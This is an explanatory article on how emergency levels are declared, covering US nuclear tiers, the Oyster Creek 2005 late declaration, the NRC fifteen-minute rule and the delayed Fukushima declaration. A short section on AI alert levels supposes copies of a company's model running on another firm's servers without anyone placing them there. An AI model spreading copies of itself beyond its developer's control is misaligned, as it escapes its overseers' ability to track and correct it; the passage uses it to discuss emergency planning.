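# Declaring Emergency Levels: Who Decides, How Fast, and Why They Hold Back

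## What an emergency declaration does and what its rules must settle

An emergency declaration is a formal decision that a dangerous situation has reached a particular level of seriousness and that the matching response should begin. Nuclear plants, hospitals, health agencies and governments define these levels in advance. A tier is one such level together with the responses that go with it. The declarer is the person or body with the power to decide that a tier applies. Most tier systems also have declaration criteria, which are conditions that planners write beforehand for the declarer to check the facts against.

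In the early hours of 6 August 2005, a shift manager at Oyster Creek, a nuclear plant in Ocean County, New Jersey, had to decide whether to declare an emergency. The plant drew cooling water from a canal through screens, and a large amount of sea grass had built up on those on the north side. Between 2:35 and 3:40 a.m., the water level in the intake fell. The emergency plan set two thresholds for that level, measured as pressure. Below 0.94 pounds per square inch, the crew had to declare an Unusual Event, the lowest of the four emergency tiers at US plants, and below 0.50, an Alert, the next tier up. The reading fell to zero, according to *Final Significance Determination for a White Finding and Notice of Violation* (2006), the letter in which the US reactor regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gave its verdict on the event.

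The NRC (2006) reported in a news release that the crew declared an Unusual Event at 4:03 a.m., when conditions were already back to normal. Nobody ever declared the Alert. AmerGen, which ran the plant, did not contest the finding and named two root causes. The shift manager had misjudged whether the emergency plan applied, so the classification did not rest on the threshold values alone, and the crew had not carried out every step of the procedure for this sort of event. The plan called for comparing one number with two others, but the shift manager seems to have made a broader judgment about whether the event was really a matter for the emergency plan, and got it wrong.

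### What a declaration sets off

Because there was no Alert, AmerGen never activated its emergency response organisation, and the operators dealt with the blocked intake without it. The NRC also pointed out that state and local agencies rely on the plant for their information and might have started responding late if things had got worse.

The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, describes the sequence that should have been followed. A reading that meets a criterion triggers a declaration, which triggers a set amount of response. At first the response is run from the control room, where the shift manager both declares the emergency and tells the outside authorities. At the Unusual Event or Alert tier, a technical support centre opens with people from engineering, maintenance, radiation protection and security, while a separate centre gathers the skilled workers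 who will make repairs. At the Alert or Site Area Emergency tier, the company staffs another facility, possibly away from the site, to coordinate outside help. Once the technical support centre is fully staffed, it takes over any further declarations, and the coordinating facility later takes them over from it. The shift manager therefore makes declarations only at the start, when the fewest people are available to consult.

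A declaration can also trigger data sharing. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* gives the operator an hour, at the Alert tier or above, to switch on an electronic link that sends plant data to the NRC. Outside the nuclear industry, a declaration often releases money or grants legal power. A US president's disaster declaration makes federal relief funds available, and a state of emergency commonly gives a government powers it does not normally have.

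Some protective actions need no declaration. In an automatic trip, a measurement triggers the action without a human decision. For example, a reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when certain readings pass their limits. This is fast, and it works whether or not the shift manager has understood the situation. But someone still has to declare an emergency to call in off-duty engineers or warn a county that it may have to evacuate people.

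The standard definitions of the four US tiers appear in the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012), industry guidance whose method the NRC has endorsed. A Notification of Unusual Event covers a potential decline in the plant's safety or a security threat, when no radioactive release requiring an off-site response is expected. An Alert means an actual or potential substantial decline in safety; any release is expected to cause only a small fraction of the doses at which the Environmental Protection Agency advises protecting the public. A Site Area Emergency involves actual or likely major failures of the functions that protect the public. A General Emergency means that substantial core damage or melting is happening or imminent and the containment may fail, or that attackers have taken physical control of the plant.

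Each tier is largely meant to prepare people for the one above it. The Unusual Event readies the operations staff, the Alert makes sure emergency personnel are at hand, and the Site Area Emergency puts the people who would run a near-site evacuation at their posts before anyone has ordered one. Missing an Alert therefore means losing the Alert's own response and, if the event becomes a General Emergency, starting the preparation for that late as well.

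Global health has its own emergency declaration, the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The Director-General of the World Health Organization declares it after hearing from a committee of outside experts.

### What the rule has to settle

A rule for declaring emergencies has to settle who declares one, on what criteria, when the clock starts, how long the declarer has, whom the declarer must notify, and who may later lower the emergency level. If the rule omits any of these, somebody has to improvise the answer during the emergency.

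US nuclear plants call their criteria for declaring an emergency "emergency action levels". Each is an observable, site-specific threshold, which may be an instrument reading, an event such as an earthquake, the result of a calculation, or the crew's entry into a particular procedure. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix E to Part 50*, the operator must agree on the first set with state and local governments, get the NRC's approval, and review the levels with those governments every year. The people who must act on a declaration therefore know in advance what will prompt one.

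Even criteria as specific as these leave room for judgment. The Nuclear Energy Institute guidance requires indications to be valid, which means staff must confirm them, for example by checking a second instrument or going to look. It also allows the emergency director, who is in charge of the response at the time, to declare a tier when no listed threshold fits but the situation reasonably meets the tier's general definition. If conditions are about to cross a threshold, the director should declare as though they already had. Conditions at the same tier do not add up to a higher one, so two Alert conditions at once still make an Alert.

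Most of that discretion favors declaring. The exceptions are narrow, such as planned maintenance that was expected to change the reading. Seven years before this edition of the guidance, however, the shift manager at Oyster Creek used judgment to keep the plant out of its emergency plan.

The clock start is the moment when the time limit begins. A rule could start the clock when the event begins, when an instrument first registers it, when a person notices the reading, or when that person understands it. These moments can be hours apart, so a time limit means little unless the rule specifies which one applies. For US plants, the clock starts when the indications are available to the operators, who then have fifteen minutes.

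Notifying outside authorities is a separate step from declaring an emergency and has its own deadlines. The plant must be able to reach the responsible state and local agencies within fifteen minutes of declaring. It calls the NRC immediately after them, and no later than an hour after the declaration. This order makes sense because the state and county are the ones that can tell people to stay indoors or leave.

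The rules must also cover step-down, the decision to lower or end a tier. The Nuclear Energy Institute recommends allowing it once the condition behind the highest tier no longer exists and the site's other requirements are met. An Alert can then drop to an Unusual Event or end. In a General Emergency, the plant ends the emergency and goes into recovery without stepping down through the lower tiers. The guidance leaves the details to plant procedures, but the plant must tell the NRC at once when the tier changes or the emergency ends.

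These arrangements may become looser. In July, the NRC (2026) proposed allowing every type of reactor to use performance-based emergency planning, which relies more on demonstrated results and less on prescribed arrangements.

### Where the time goes

The people a declaration is meant to protect care about the total delay between the start of the trouble and the protective action. That delay has five consecutive parts. Detection lasts until a sign of the trouble reaches someone. Assessment lasts until someone has worked out what the sign means and whether it meets the criteria. Declaration lasts until the formal decision, notification until the outside authorities know, and response until the protective action is in place.

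An invented example shows the effect of a time limit on only one part of the process. A chemical depot's only timing rule is that its director must declare an emergency within fifteen minutes of a laboratory result that meets the criteria. The depot has two similar leaks a year apart. Between the two leaks, the managers start requiring the laboratory to confirm every result with a second sample, to avoid false alarms.

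| Stage | Ends when | First leak | Second leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The gas alarm sounds | 20 min | 20 min |
| Assessment | The laboratory reports its result | 30 min | 75 min |
| Declaration | The director declares | 10 min | 5 min |
| Notification | The county emergency office knows | 25 min | 25 min |
| Response | The neighbours are indoors | 35 min | 35 min |
| Total | | 120 min | 160 min |

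The director met the limit both times and was quicker the second time, but the neighbours waited forty minutes longer. Nobody cheated, and a second sample is a reasonable precaution. The extra work fell outside the director's part, which was the only part anyone timed. Starting the clock at the gas alarm would count the laboratory's time towards the limit. The director would then sometimes have to declare before the result is in, which some directors will not like.

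The US nuclear rule avoids most of this because its clock starts with the indications and covers both assessment and declaration. The exception is criteria that depend on an analysis, such as a chemistry sample or a dose calculation. For those, the Nuclear Energy Institute guidance starts the clock only when the result is available. The NRC expects plants to be able to finish the analysis "within a reasonable period of time" but sets no specific limit. For later steps, the Code of Federal Regulations sets a design goal of about fifteen minutes for alerting the public near the plant. It requires an estimate of how long evacuation would take but sets no maximum.

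### Declaring too little and declaring too much

Under-declaration is declaring a tier late, declaring one that is too low, or not declaring at all when the facts meet the criteria. In a single night, Oyster Creek declared an Unusual Event late and failed to declare an Alert. Over-declaration is declaring a tier that is too high, or declaring any tier when the facts do not meet the criteria. Both errors can hurt people. The Nuclear Energy Institute calls the health and safety risks of underestimating a threat obvious, but notes that an unnecessary evacuation can also do harm.

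Each decision should be judged by the criteria and what the declarer could know at the time, because the outcome is a poor guide. If a valid reading crosses the Alert line and the shift manager declares, the declaration was correct even if the trouble then clears up by itself and it looks like a false alarm the next morning. The same standard applies to a failure to declare, as at Oyster Creek. The water came back and the night ended without an accident, but the NRC issued a "white" finding, its label for an issue of low to moderate safety significance. It was the plant's second white finding in emergency preparedness within a year, and the two moved Oyster Creek into a category with closer oversight.

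Under the 2012 guidance, if staff discover afterwards that a condition met a criterion but has since gone away, they should not declare an emergency. By then, a declaration would have no response left to start. Instead, they report the condition to the NRC within an hour of discovering it and tell the state and local agencies. The guidance treats a brief event differently if it ends while the crew is still assessing it. For example, if the automatic trip fails and an operator then shuts the reactor down by hand, the crew must still declare the tier that the failure called for.

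### Capability thresholds and AI alert levels

AI developers have tiers too, but most of their published tiers measure a model's abilities rather than an emergency. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. One example would be the ability to give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Testing whether a model has reached a threshold usually takes weeks, and testers can run more tests if the results are unclear.

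An AI alert level describes the danger of a current event or trend. Suppose an engineer finds copies of a company's model running on another firm's servers, and nobody put them there. The model's capabilities are the same as the day before, so it has crossed no new capability threshold. But the danger is quite different, and someone may have to declare an alert level within minutes, while the copies are still few enough to find. A model can also pass a capability threshold in a test while it is securely contained and there is no emergency.

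Assessing a capability threshold is more like licensing a reactor than declaring a nuclear Alert, because a committee can do it, with time for drafts and second opinions. Some alert levels would also allow that pace, such as one that tracked a slow rise in AI-assisted fraud over several months. But the engineer at two in the morning has about as little time as the shift manager at Oyster Creek had, and needs to know beforehand which facts count and who is allowed to decide.

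## Choosing who declares: a shift manager or a head of government

The United States lets a nuclear plant's shift manager, an employee of the company that runs the reactor, make the first emergency declaration without waiting for company executives or the NRC. Japan left the declaration to its prime minister, who in March 2011 had to declare a nuclear emergency while also dealing with an earthquake and a tsunami.

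### What the shift manager decides alone

The American arrangement took shape after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when the NRC and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wrote a joint standard for emergency plans. That standard, *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness* (1980), requires each plant to have an emergency coordinator on shift at all times, with the authority to "immediately and unilaterally initiate any emergency actions", including advising outside authorities on how to protect the public. At the start of an emergency, the coordinator is normally the shift manager.

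The coordinator has to carry out some duties in person. Each plant writes its own list of these duties, but every list must include deciding whether to notify the off-site authorities and whether to recommend protective action to them. Declaring the emergency tier is not explicitly required to be on the list, but in practice it is hard to separate from notifying, because the first message to the state and counties has to include the tier.

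NRC and FEMA's *NUREG-0654/FEMA-REP-1, Rev.2* (2015), a draft revision put out for comment, softened the wording by giving the same two decisions as examples of what the coordinator "should not" delegate. The draft's model staffing table is clearer about declarations. An adviser evaluates the plant's condition and recommends a tier, and a communicator makes the calls, but only the shift manager can approve the tier. The final revision came out in 2019, and NRC's *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025) lists both it and the 1980 edition as guidance for meeting the rules.

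So much responsibility fell to one person because there might be little time to act. NRC and FEMA estimated in 1980 that a major release could begin anywhere from half an hour to several hours after an accident started. People nearby might need to take shelter within half an hour of someone recognising the hazard, or sooner. Until then, many companies' plans had required staff to measure radioactivity before calling anyone outside. The new criteria had them go by the state of the plant instead, because a failing cooling system can give warning before anything escapes, and control room staff see that warning first.

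The 2015 draft set target times for the handover from the shift manager to the emergency centres. An emergency coordinator should reach the technical support centre within 60 minutes of an Alert or higher. An emergency director should reach the company's emergency operations facility within 60 minutes of a Site Area Emergency or higher. Until one of them formally takes over, the shift manager remains responsible for declaring the emergency level.

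Plants also settle in advance who these people are. *Emergency Classification and Actions*, an older procedure from the Palisades Nuclear Plant in Michigan, makes the shift supervisor the site emergency director until plant management takes over, in an order the plant manager publishes in a memo. The emergency director is a senior manager of the company that owns the plant, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants*. So authority moves up through the company and never passes to the regulator or the governor. The NRC's chair can separately declare an emergency and take over the whole Commission's functions for dealing with it. That changes who is in charge at the regulator, and the plant does not have to wait for it.

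### From a water level to a tier

A shift manager can reasonably declare an emergency level alone because other people did much of the thinking beforehand. One example is the criterion for a boiling-water reactor that will not shut down. In this type of reactor, water turns to steam in the same vessel that holds the fuel. David Young of the Nuclear Energy Institute described part of the criterion in a question to the NRC, *Emergency Preparedness Frequently Asked Question* (Young, 2026).

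Suppose a reading passes a safety limit, the automatic trip fails to shut the reactor down, and the operators then try by hand and fail too. They watch the water level in the vessel drop. Their emergency procedures specify the lowest level at which the part of the core still under water makes enough steam to cool the exposed part and keep the metal around the fuel below 1,500°F (about 815°C). If the crew cannot get the water back above that level and keep it there, the plant has met the criterion for a Site Area Emergency. The shift manager declares one, and the calls to the state and counties follow.

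To declare an emergency level, control room staff need to know whether the reactor shut down and what the water level is. They don't have to estimate the chance of a meltdown or the radiation dose in the nearest town. Young explains that the guidance takes such values from the emergency procedures because operators already know them and can therefore make declarations more quickly and accurately. Someone still has to judge when the water level will not recover.

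The mark can also be wrong in a particular case, which was the point of Young's question. If enough steam is flowing through the core, the fuel stays cool even with the water below the mark, so a crew could have to declare a Site Area Emergency when the core was adequately cooled. Young submitted the question in June 2026 and proposed that the criterion require both low water and low steam flow. Whatever the NRC decides, engineers should debate the criterion in advance, so that a shift manager doesn't have to do so in the fifteen minutes the rules allow for a declaration.

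When no listed threshold fits, the declarer can fall back on the Nuclear Energy Institute's judgment clause. If a fire had also destroyed the water-level instruments in the same failed shutdown, the shift manager could not show that the water was below the mark. But a reactor that will not shut down, with a core nobody can check, looks very much like a likely major failure of the functions that protect the public. That is the definition of a Site Area Emergency, and the shift manager could declare one on that judgment alone.

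The clause adds to the written criteria but does not allow a shift manager to disregard a criterion that the readings plainly meet. Something close to that happened at Oyster Creek. A draft of the later edition of the Nuclear Energy Institute guidance also narrows what counts as judgment. Under the draft, the shift manager must consider everything that bears on a criterion, including the reactor's operating mode and the notes and technical explanation printed with the criterion.

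### Declaring without evacuating anyone

A US shift manager can declare an emergency but does not order anybody to leave home. Under Wisconsin Emergency Management's *Radiological Annex* (2024), the shift manager approves the plant's recommendation on protective action. The chief elected official of each county near the plant then decides what action to take, with advice from the plant and the state's radiological coordinator, a health department specialist on call day and night. The county's emergency management director carries out the decision.

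What the state and counties do depends on the tier:

- **Unusual Event:** the state's duty centre passes on the news, and officials hold a call with the plant and the counties.
- **Alert:** the county emergency centres open, along with a joint press centre and a telephone line for the public.
- **Site Area Emergency:** the counties open reception centres for evacuees, and may decide to evacuate schools and day-care centres.
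- **General Emergency:** the plant sends its recommendation and the state coordinator prepares another. The counties decide on a joint call, then sound the sirens or send alerts to phones.

This lowers the stakes of declaring for the shift manager. If an Alert turns out to be unnecessary, some officials have been woken for nothing. If a declaration automatically evacuated two counties, the shift manager would want to be much surer before making it, and becoming surer takes time. Delay matters in Wisconsin because state resources generally need four to six hours to reach the counties around a plant, and a release could start well before then.

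The split also leaves each decision to people who have the relevant information. Control room operators know the state of the core, while county officials know which road is closed and how many people in the nursing home cannot walk. The NRC and FEMA criteria call for state and local governments to consider these local conditions when they act on the plant's advice. Because the split adds a step, the plant has to demonstrate that the authorities can promptly decide whether to alert the public once the plant notifies them.

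Still, declaring has consequences for the company even at the lower tiers. In Wisconsin an Alert already brings press advisories, so the company can expect to be on the news that day. At the top tier, the plant's declaration is less separate from the county's decision, because the plant's advice arrives with the declaration and a county official would find it hard to reject. How well this works under pressure is largely unknown. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*, no US plant has had a General Emergency since the criteria were introduced after Three Mile Island, so confidence in this part of the system comes from exercises.

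### An automatic shutdown and a human declaration

The automatic trip is the fastest step in the arrangement, and it happens without a human decision. Engineers can set its limit cautiously, since a needless trip mainly loses the company some electricity.

Software could presumably declare some emergencies in the same way. The two pressure thresholds at Oyster Creek only required comparing numbers. The failed-shutdown criterion is harder, because a computer would have to predict whether the crew can recover the water level. It would also have to detect broken instruments. False declarations can do more harm than lost electricity, because officials who have turned out for several of them may be slower the next time. A trip also only stops the chain reaction, and the fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling for a long time afterwards.

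When the earthquake struck Japan on 11 March 2011, eleven reactors at four sites on the north-east coast shut down automatically, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute. They included the three running at Fukushima Daiichi, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Nobody had to give permission. The tsunami then knocked out most of the power the plant needed for cooling, and three cores were eventually damaged.

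### Fukushima: from the operator's notice to the declaration

Under the Japanese law of the time, the prime minister declared a nuclear emergency. The operator first had to notify the government of certain events. If an event was serious enough, the industry minister reported it to the prime minister with a draft declaration for him to issue. Two official investigations later reconstructed the afternoon, one by a cabinet-appointed committee and one by an independent commission of the Diet, Japan's parliament.

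| Time, 11 March 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:46 | The earthquake strikes and the running reactors shut down automatically |
| About 15:35 | The largest tsunami wave reaches the plant |
| 15:42 | TEPCO notifies the government that the plant has lost AC power |
| 16:45 | TEPCO notifies it that emergency cooling water may not be reaching reactors 1 and 2 |
| About 17:42 | The industry minister asks the prime minister to approve a declaration |
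| About 18:12 | The prime minister leaves for a meeting with other party leaders |
| 19:03 | The prime minister declares a nuclear emergency |
| 20:50 | Fukushima prefecture tells people within 2 km of the plant to leave |
| 21:23 | The prime minister orders evacuation within 3 km and sheltering out to 10 km |

TEPCO sent its first notice within minutes of the power failing. Its second notice called for an emergency declaration, which came two hours and eighteen minutes later. The request took nearly an hour to reach the prime minister, Naoto Kan. Officials at the nuclear regulator, then part of the industry ministry, first had to prepare the minister, Banri Kaieda, to report to him. Kan spent about half an hour asking about the state of the reactors and the legal basis for a declaration. He then went to a previously scheduled meeting of party leaders and did not approve the declaration until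 he returned.

A US shift manager with the same information would have had fifteen minutes to declare an emergency. Cooling water that may not be reaching two reactors meets the definition of at least a Site Area Emergency, even if no gauge confirms it. The staff at Fukushima acted about as quickly as the US rule requires, under dreadful conditions, and nearly all the delay came after they had reported the problem outside the plant.

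How much harm the delay caused is less clear. The first explosion, at reactor 1, came the following afternoon, so nearby residents had most of a day between the evacuation order and the worst of that reactor's releases. A two-hour delay could have mattered far more in a faster accident.

### What each declarer is good at

The case for the shift manager is mostly about the first hour. Shift managers are always on site and awake, they are trained on the criteria, and they can send someone to look at a valve. A prime minister has to be found and briefed, probably by people who have just been briefed themselves, and a disaster big enough to disable a nuclear plant is likely to have caused other emergencies that need the prime minister's attention. Kan was also dealing with a devastated coastline. It would be unfair to expect him to know the emergency law by heart as well, but a system that required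 his approval depended on him or someone beside him knowing it.

The case for the head of government is that an emergency's effects reach beyond the plant. The earthquake hit four nuclear sites at once, and no shift manager at any of them could see conditions at the other three. Only the national government could send soldiers or decide which site got the spare generators. Orders to abandon homes and farms also take away people's liberty and sometimes their living. Those people have good reason to want an elected official to answer for the decision, rather than a company employee, even one with good readings.

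These arguments concern different decisions, which the two countries grouped differently. In Japan, the prime minister's declaration set up the national emergency headquarters and made evacuation instructions possible. Kan's questions were sensible before such a large step. If the plant had been able to make an earlier, smaller declaration that only sent people to their posts, he could have asked them while the response was already getting under way.

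Fukushima was a single accident in the middle of a national catastrophe, so it cannot show how much of the delay came from the declarer's rank and how much from the seriousness of the declaration. But the American division of authority deals with both causes, because it gives the early, low-stakes decision to the person at the site and leaves the high-stakes one to officials who answer to voters. Other arrangements are possible. In the global health system, for example, a senior official declares after hearing from an expert committee.

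### The owner's employee

The obvious objection to the American choice is that the shift manager works for the plant's owner. A declaration brings reporters and investigators, and it may well keep a profitable reactor shut longer. Handing the decision to senior staff makes this conflict of interest worse, if anything, because they are closer to the company's finances. Nothing in the NRC's account of Oyster Creek suggests that the shift manager was protecting the company, but someone who was could have made the same mistake.

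The usual reply is that written criteria leave little room for self-interest, and that outsiders check both the criteria and their use. The checks on the criteria are fairly detailed. Holtec Decommissioning International's *License Amendment Request to Revise the Palisades Nuclear Plant Site Emergency Plan* (2024) quotes the NRC's 2011 review of the criteria used at Palisades. The NRC's staff looked at whether the thresholds were objective and observable, whether the tiers rose with the threat to the public, and whether the scheme was consistent with those at similar plants. They also noted that the scheme gave the tag numbers of individual instruments. The more alike the plants are, the harder it is for one of them to explain why it did not declare.

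But the industry has a good deal of influence over the criteria. Staff from Exelon, Entergy and other operators helped prepare the 2012 edition of the guidance before the NRC endorsed it. After the 2011 review, Palisades revised its own criteria several times without asking the NRC first. The rules allow this when a change does not make the emergency plan less effective. The plant itself concluded that the changes were administrative or minor, and they may well have been. The NRC got a summary of them in 2024, when Holtec wanted to restart the closed plant, and later approved the plant's emergency plan for renewed operation.

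Reviewers also check how the criteria are used. People with no direct responsibility for a plant's emergency programme must review every part of it at least once every 24 months, although the NRC's wording does not rule out colleagues from the same company. NRC inspectors treat classification as one of the four planning standards that matter most for risk.

These safeguards limit a conflict of interest better when the criterion is a number than when it calls for judgment. If the plant records the reading, an inspector can compare it with the threshold months later without asking what anyone was thinking, as the NRC did at Oyster Creek. The judgment clause is much harder to police. If a shift manager decides that an unusual situation does not quite amount to a Site Area Emergency, an inspector can check that decision only against a general definition, and may not be able to tell whether the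 manager was being cautious or self-interested.

Moving the declaration to the government would not remove the company's interest either. Kan could act only on what TEPCO had reported, and a regulator that declared emergencies from its headquarters would also need the plant's readings. At Oyster Creek, the operator did not have to switch on its data link to the NRC because nobody had declared an Alert.

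## Setting the time limit: the fifteen-minute rule at US nuclear plants

A US shift manager can declare an emergency alone, but until 2011 no federal regulation set a time limit for doing so. The regulations did give plants fifteen minutes to notify state and local authorities, but that period began only when the emergency was declared, so a plant that took an hour to declare and then ten minutes to make the calls would have met its deadline. The NRC tried for about 25 years to speed up declarations by other means before it added a time limit to the regulations.

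### From a notice to a regulation

In 1985 the NRC notified the industry of two cases in which plants had been very late in declaring a real emergency or telling the authorities about one, and said it expected timely declarations. By 1995 delays were still happening in both exercises and real events, and NRC staff had also noticed a lack of urgency. In a position paper that year, they told inspectors that fifteen minutes was a reasonable goal for choosing an emergency level once the indications were available in the control room.

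The NRC's *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011), the notice that announced the eventual regulation, explains why the limit is fifteen minutes. By 1995 the declaration criteria were developed enough that a crew who knew the plant's condition could identify the right emergency level fairly quickly. The staff also believed that a delay of up to fifteen minutes would have very little effect on the wider response. The limit is therefore a judgment about how quickly a crew can classify an emergency and how much delay the response can tolerate, and nobody seems to have derived it from the speed of a particular accident.

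The goal was not a requirement, but inspectors used it to evaluate how a plant had handled a real emergency. It later became part of a performance indicator that the industry proposed and the NRC approved. Plants reported high scores for classifying emergencies in drills and exercises, but the NRC found "several instances" of inappropriate delay in real events.

All of these delays involved Unusual Events or Alerts, the two lowest tiers, and none of the events called for action to protect the public. The NRC therefore argued that the same weaknesses could appear in a future accident that threatened more people. This extrapolation is reasonable because a crew goes through the same steps whatever the tier. The high drill scores are weak evidence against the NRC's argument, because a crew in a drill knows that an emergency is coming.

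Oyster Creek fits the pattern, since its crew declared an emergency at least 23 minutes after the reading crossed the first threshold. But "several" is vague, and without the total number of real declarations in the same years, we can't tell how common late declarations were.

The NRC considered taking no action but rejected this because the problem would remain. It also considered relying on the voluntary indicator, but plants had declared emergencies late while the indicator was already in use. New guidance would not have helped much either, because guidance describes acceptable ways to meet a requirement, and there was no requirement on timing. An inspector could criticise a plant for taking forty minutes but could not cite a violation of any time limit in the regulations. The NRC concluded that it had to amend the regulations.

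A staff review in 2006 identified twelve high-priority problems in emergency preparedness, including slow declarations. The commissioners approved a proposed rule in April 2009, and the public submitted 687 comments on the full set of changes. The final rule came out on 23 November 2011 and took effect a month later.

The fifteen-minute rule applies only to power reactors. The NRC had asked whether research reactors and other non-power reactors should face the same limit, with a 2008 incident in mind. A tornado had damaged a building that housed a non-power reactor, and the NRC could have sent help sooner and with better information if it had been notified earlier. The NRC decided that the question needed more analysis and left those reactors out.

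### When the clock starts

The rule imposes two separate duties. The plant must be able to assess the situation, choose a tier and declare it within fifteen minutes of the indications becoming available. It must also declare promptly once the crew has identified the right tier, so a crew that does this in four minutes cannot wait out the other eleven. Dale Klein, then the NRC's chairman, pressed for separating the two duties in his vote on the draft, recorded in NRC's *Proposed Rule Related to Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2009).

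Under the NRC's interim staff guidance, *Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants* (2011), the fifteen minutes begin when an instrument reading, alarm, computer display or spoken report that matches a criterion first becomes available to any "plant operator". The term covers any staff member qualified by training and experience to judge whether the information is valid and compare it with the criteria. They need not be the shift manager or even hold an operator's licence. Chemists, radiation technicians, maintenance workers and security guards do not count, because their job is to report a problem to the control room, not assess it.

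The fifteen minutes start when the information is available in the control room, so a crew cannot gain time by failing to notice it. If a guard sees smoke at 01:52 and reports it to the control room at 02:00, the clock starts at 02:00. If an alarm sounds in the control room at 02:00 and nobody looks at it until 02:06, the crew has already used six of its fifteen minutes.

Time spent checking the information also counts toward the fifteen minutes. The NRC counts from the original alarm because that is when the information first became available. If the person declaring the emergency is in another building, the time it takes to pass the information there counts too.

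Some criteria depend on an analysis, and for these the fifteen-minute limit starts only when the result is available. The NRC expects plants to start and finish the analysis with a sense of urgency and to have the necessary expertise on shift. A plant that had to call in a chemist from home would have trouble meeting that expectation.

During the public comment period, some people asked for a looser limit for the Unusual Event, the least dangerous tier. The NRC replied that nobody knows an event is only an Unusual Event until the crew has finished classifying it. An accident can also begin at a higher tier. A looser limit would have let a crew delay classification by assuming the problem was minor.

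### Repairs and the grace period

A crew can and should work on a fault during the fifteen minutes, but it cannot delay the declaration to see whether the repair succeeds. The NRC staff ruled out such delays in 1995, and the 2011 rule repeats that the fifteen minutes are not a grace period. Crews might otherwise be tempted to wait, because operators are trained to fix faults and may be able to restore the plant before the deadline, leaving nothing to declare.

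If a water level falls below its threshold at 02:00 and the crew recognises this at 02:03, the declaration is due then, even if an operator expects to restore the level by 02:10. The repair may fail, and the outside authorities would then have lost the minutes the crew spent waiting for it to work. A crew that declares only when it thinks it cannot fix the problem will also tend to declare late in accidents where it overestimates its ability to do so.

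Some criteria allow time for a repair because they include a duration. The NRC gives the example of a fire that the plant has not put out within fifteen minutes of detection. If the fire brigade puts it out in twelve minutes, the fire does not meet the criterion and the crew does not have to declare an emergency. If it is still burning at fifteen minutes, the crew must declare at the first opportunity. A shift manager who is on the phone to the fire brigade may finish the call but should declare immediately afterward.

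The two fifteen-minute periods in this example run at the same time. If a fire alarm sounds at 02:00, the declaration is due at about 02:15. A plant that added another fifteen minutes for assessment would declare at 02:30, although there would be nothing left to assess. Confirming the fire does not restart the count, because it only establishes that the fire was burning when the alarm sounded.

The right response is less clear when the fire brigade reports after five minutes that it cannot put the fire out. An early version of the rule implied that the plant would have to declare at once, ten minutes before the criterion was met. Klein objected that this might bring notification forward by a few minutes but was not worth the burden on plants and inspectors. The guidance encourages an early declaration without requiring one, as he wanted. The Nuclear Energy Institute's advice to declare when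 a threshold is about to be crossed therefore goes further than the regulation.

### A capability, with room for delay

Crews might reasonably resent a fifteen-minute deadline, because it could distract them from the reactor in the first minutes of an accident or rush them into choosing the wrong emergency level. The NRC addressed this mainly by writing the limit as a capability criterion, which requires the plant to "maintain the capability" to declare within fifteen minutes. Under a performance criterion, any declaration after fifteen minutes would have been a violation, regardless of what else the crew was doing.

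The NRC accepts a later declaration in a real emergency if the delay meets all of these conditions:

- It had no significant effect on measures to protect the public.
- The crew was busy with something else that public safety needed immediately, so that declaring late was the lesser risk.
- The company could not reasonably have foreseen and prevented the cause.
- State and local authorities still had the chance to act.

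Inspectors generally issue no finding when necessary safety work delays a declaration and the outside authorities can still act. Suppose the crew is about to declare at 02:13 when a cooling pump stops, and the shift manager has to direct its restart until 02:19. If the pump was important to safety and its failure was a surprise, inspectors would probably accept a declaration at 02:20. They would judge the delay differently if the shift manager was busy only because the company had understaffed the shift. NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2015), the manual that inspectors use to grade such failures, treats a delay that the company could have foreseen and prevented as a likely failure of preparation.

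The conditions about harm are weaker than they look because most declared emergencies stay mild, and almost any delay in a mild event turns out to be harmless. An inspector who relied on those conditions alone could excuse nearly every delay. The other two conditions are stricter because they depend on what the crew was doing and how the company had prepared, which a mild outcome doesn't change.

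Because the rule requires plants to be capable of declaring an emergency within fifteen minutes, the NRC can also act before an emergency happens. If the rule tested only the result, the NRC would have to wait for a late declaration. A plant lacks the capability if its procedure starts the clock at the wrong moment, or if nobody on a night shift is free to compare readings with the criteria, and an inspector can find either problem on an ordinary visit. The NRC manual therefore separates failures of preparation from failures during an actual event.

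Responding to an emergency can distract staff from making required calls. During a fire at one plant in April 1991, the operator failed to notify some of its key emergency staff. The draft rule in the NRC voting record cites this as an example of what can happen when too few people are on shift. The remedy was therefore more staff rather than a longer deadline. The 2011 rule requires each plant to show by detailed analysis that nobody with an emergency duty has other duties that would prevent them from doing it on time. The NRC also expects the company to provide enough qualified people, clear thresholds and suitable aids for the crew to declare an emergency without interfering with plant operations.

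The fifteen-minute limit probably causes some errors when the evidence is ambiguous and the crew has to choose at the fourteenth minute. However, it leaves time to check a doubtful reading against another instrument, and most criteria require a comparison rather than a diagnosis. If the crew picks too low a tier, the emergency centres can raise it as they continue assessing the plant after they open. Near the bottom of the scale, choosing too high a tier does little harm. High drill scores suggest that crews can usually classify an emergency correctly in the time allowed, at least in a drill.

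### A worked timeline

If a reading that meets a criterion appears in the control room at 02:00, the shift manager must declare the emergency by 02:15. If the declaration comes at 02:15, the plant has until 02:30 to notify state and local authorities. It must then notify the NRC as soon as possible, and by 03:15 at the latest.

The later deadlines in the NRC training text run from the declaration. If a shift manager declares at 02:04, the plant must notify the state and counties by 02:19 and the NRC by 03:04. A late declaration pushes them all back by the length of the delay.

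Starting the clock at the wrong moment can delay a declaration even when nobody is slow. Suppose the crew takes ten minutes to confirm the reading with a second instrument and another four to reach the shift manager. The table compares the NRC's clock start with two that a plant might find more natural, assuming the plant uses all the time allowed at each step.

| Latest time for each step | Clock starts when the reading is available (02:00) | Clock starts when the crew has confirmed it (02:10) | Clock starts when the shift manager hears of it (02:14) |
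|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 02:15 | 02:25 | 02:29 |
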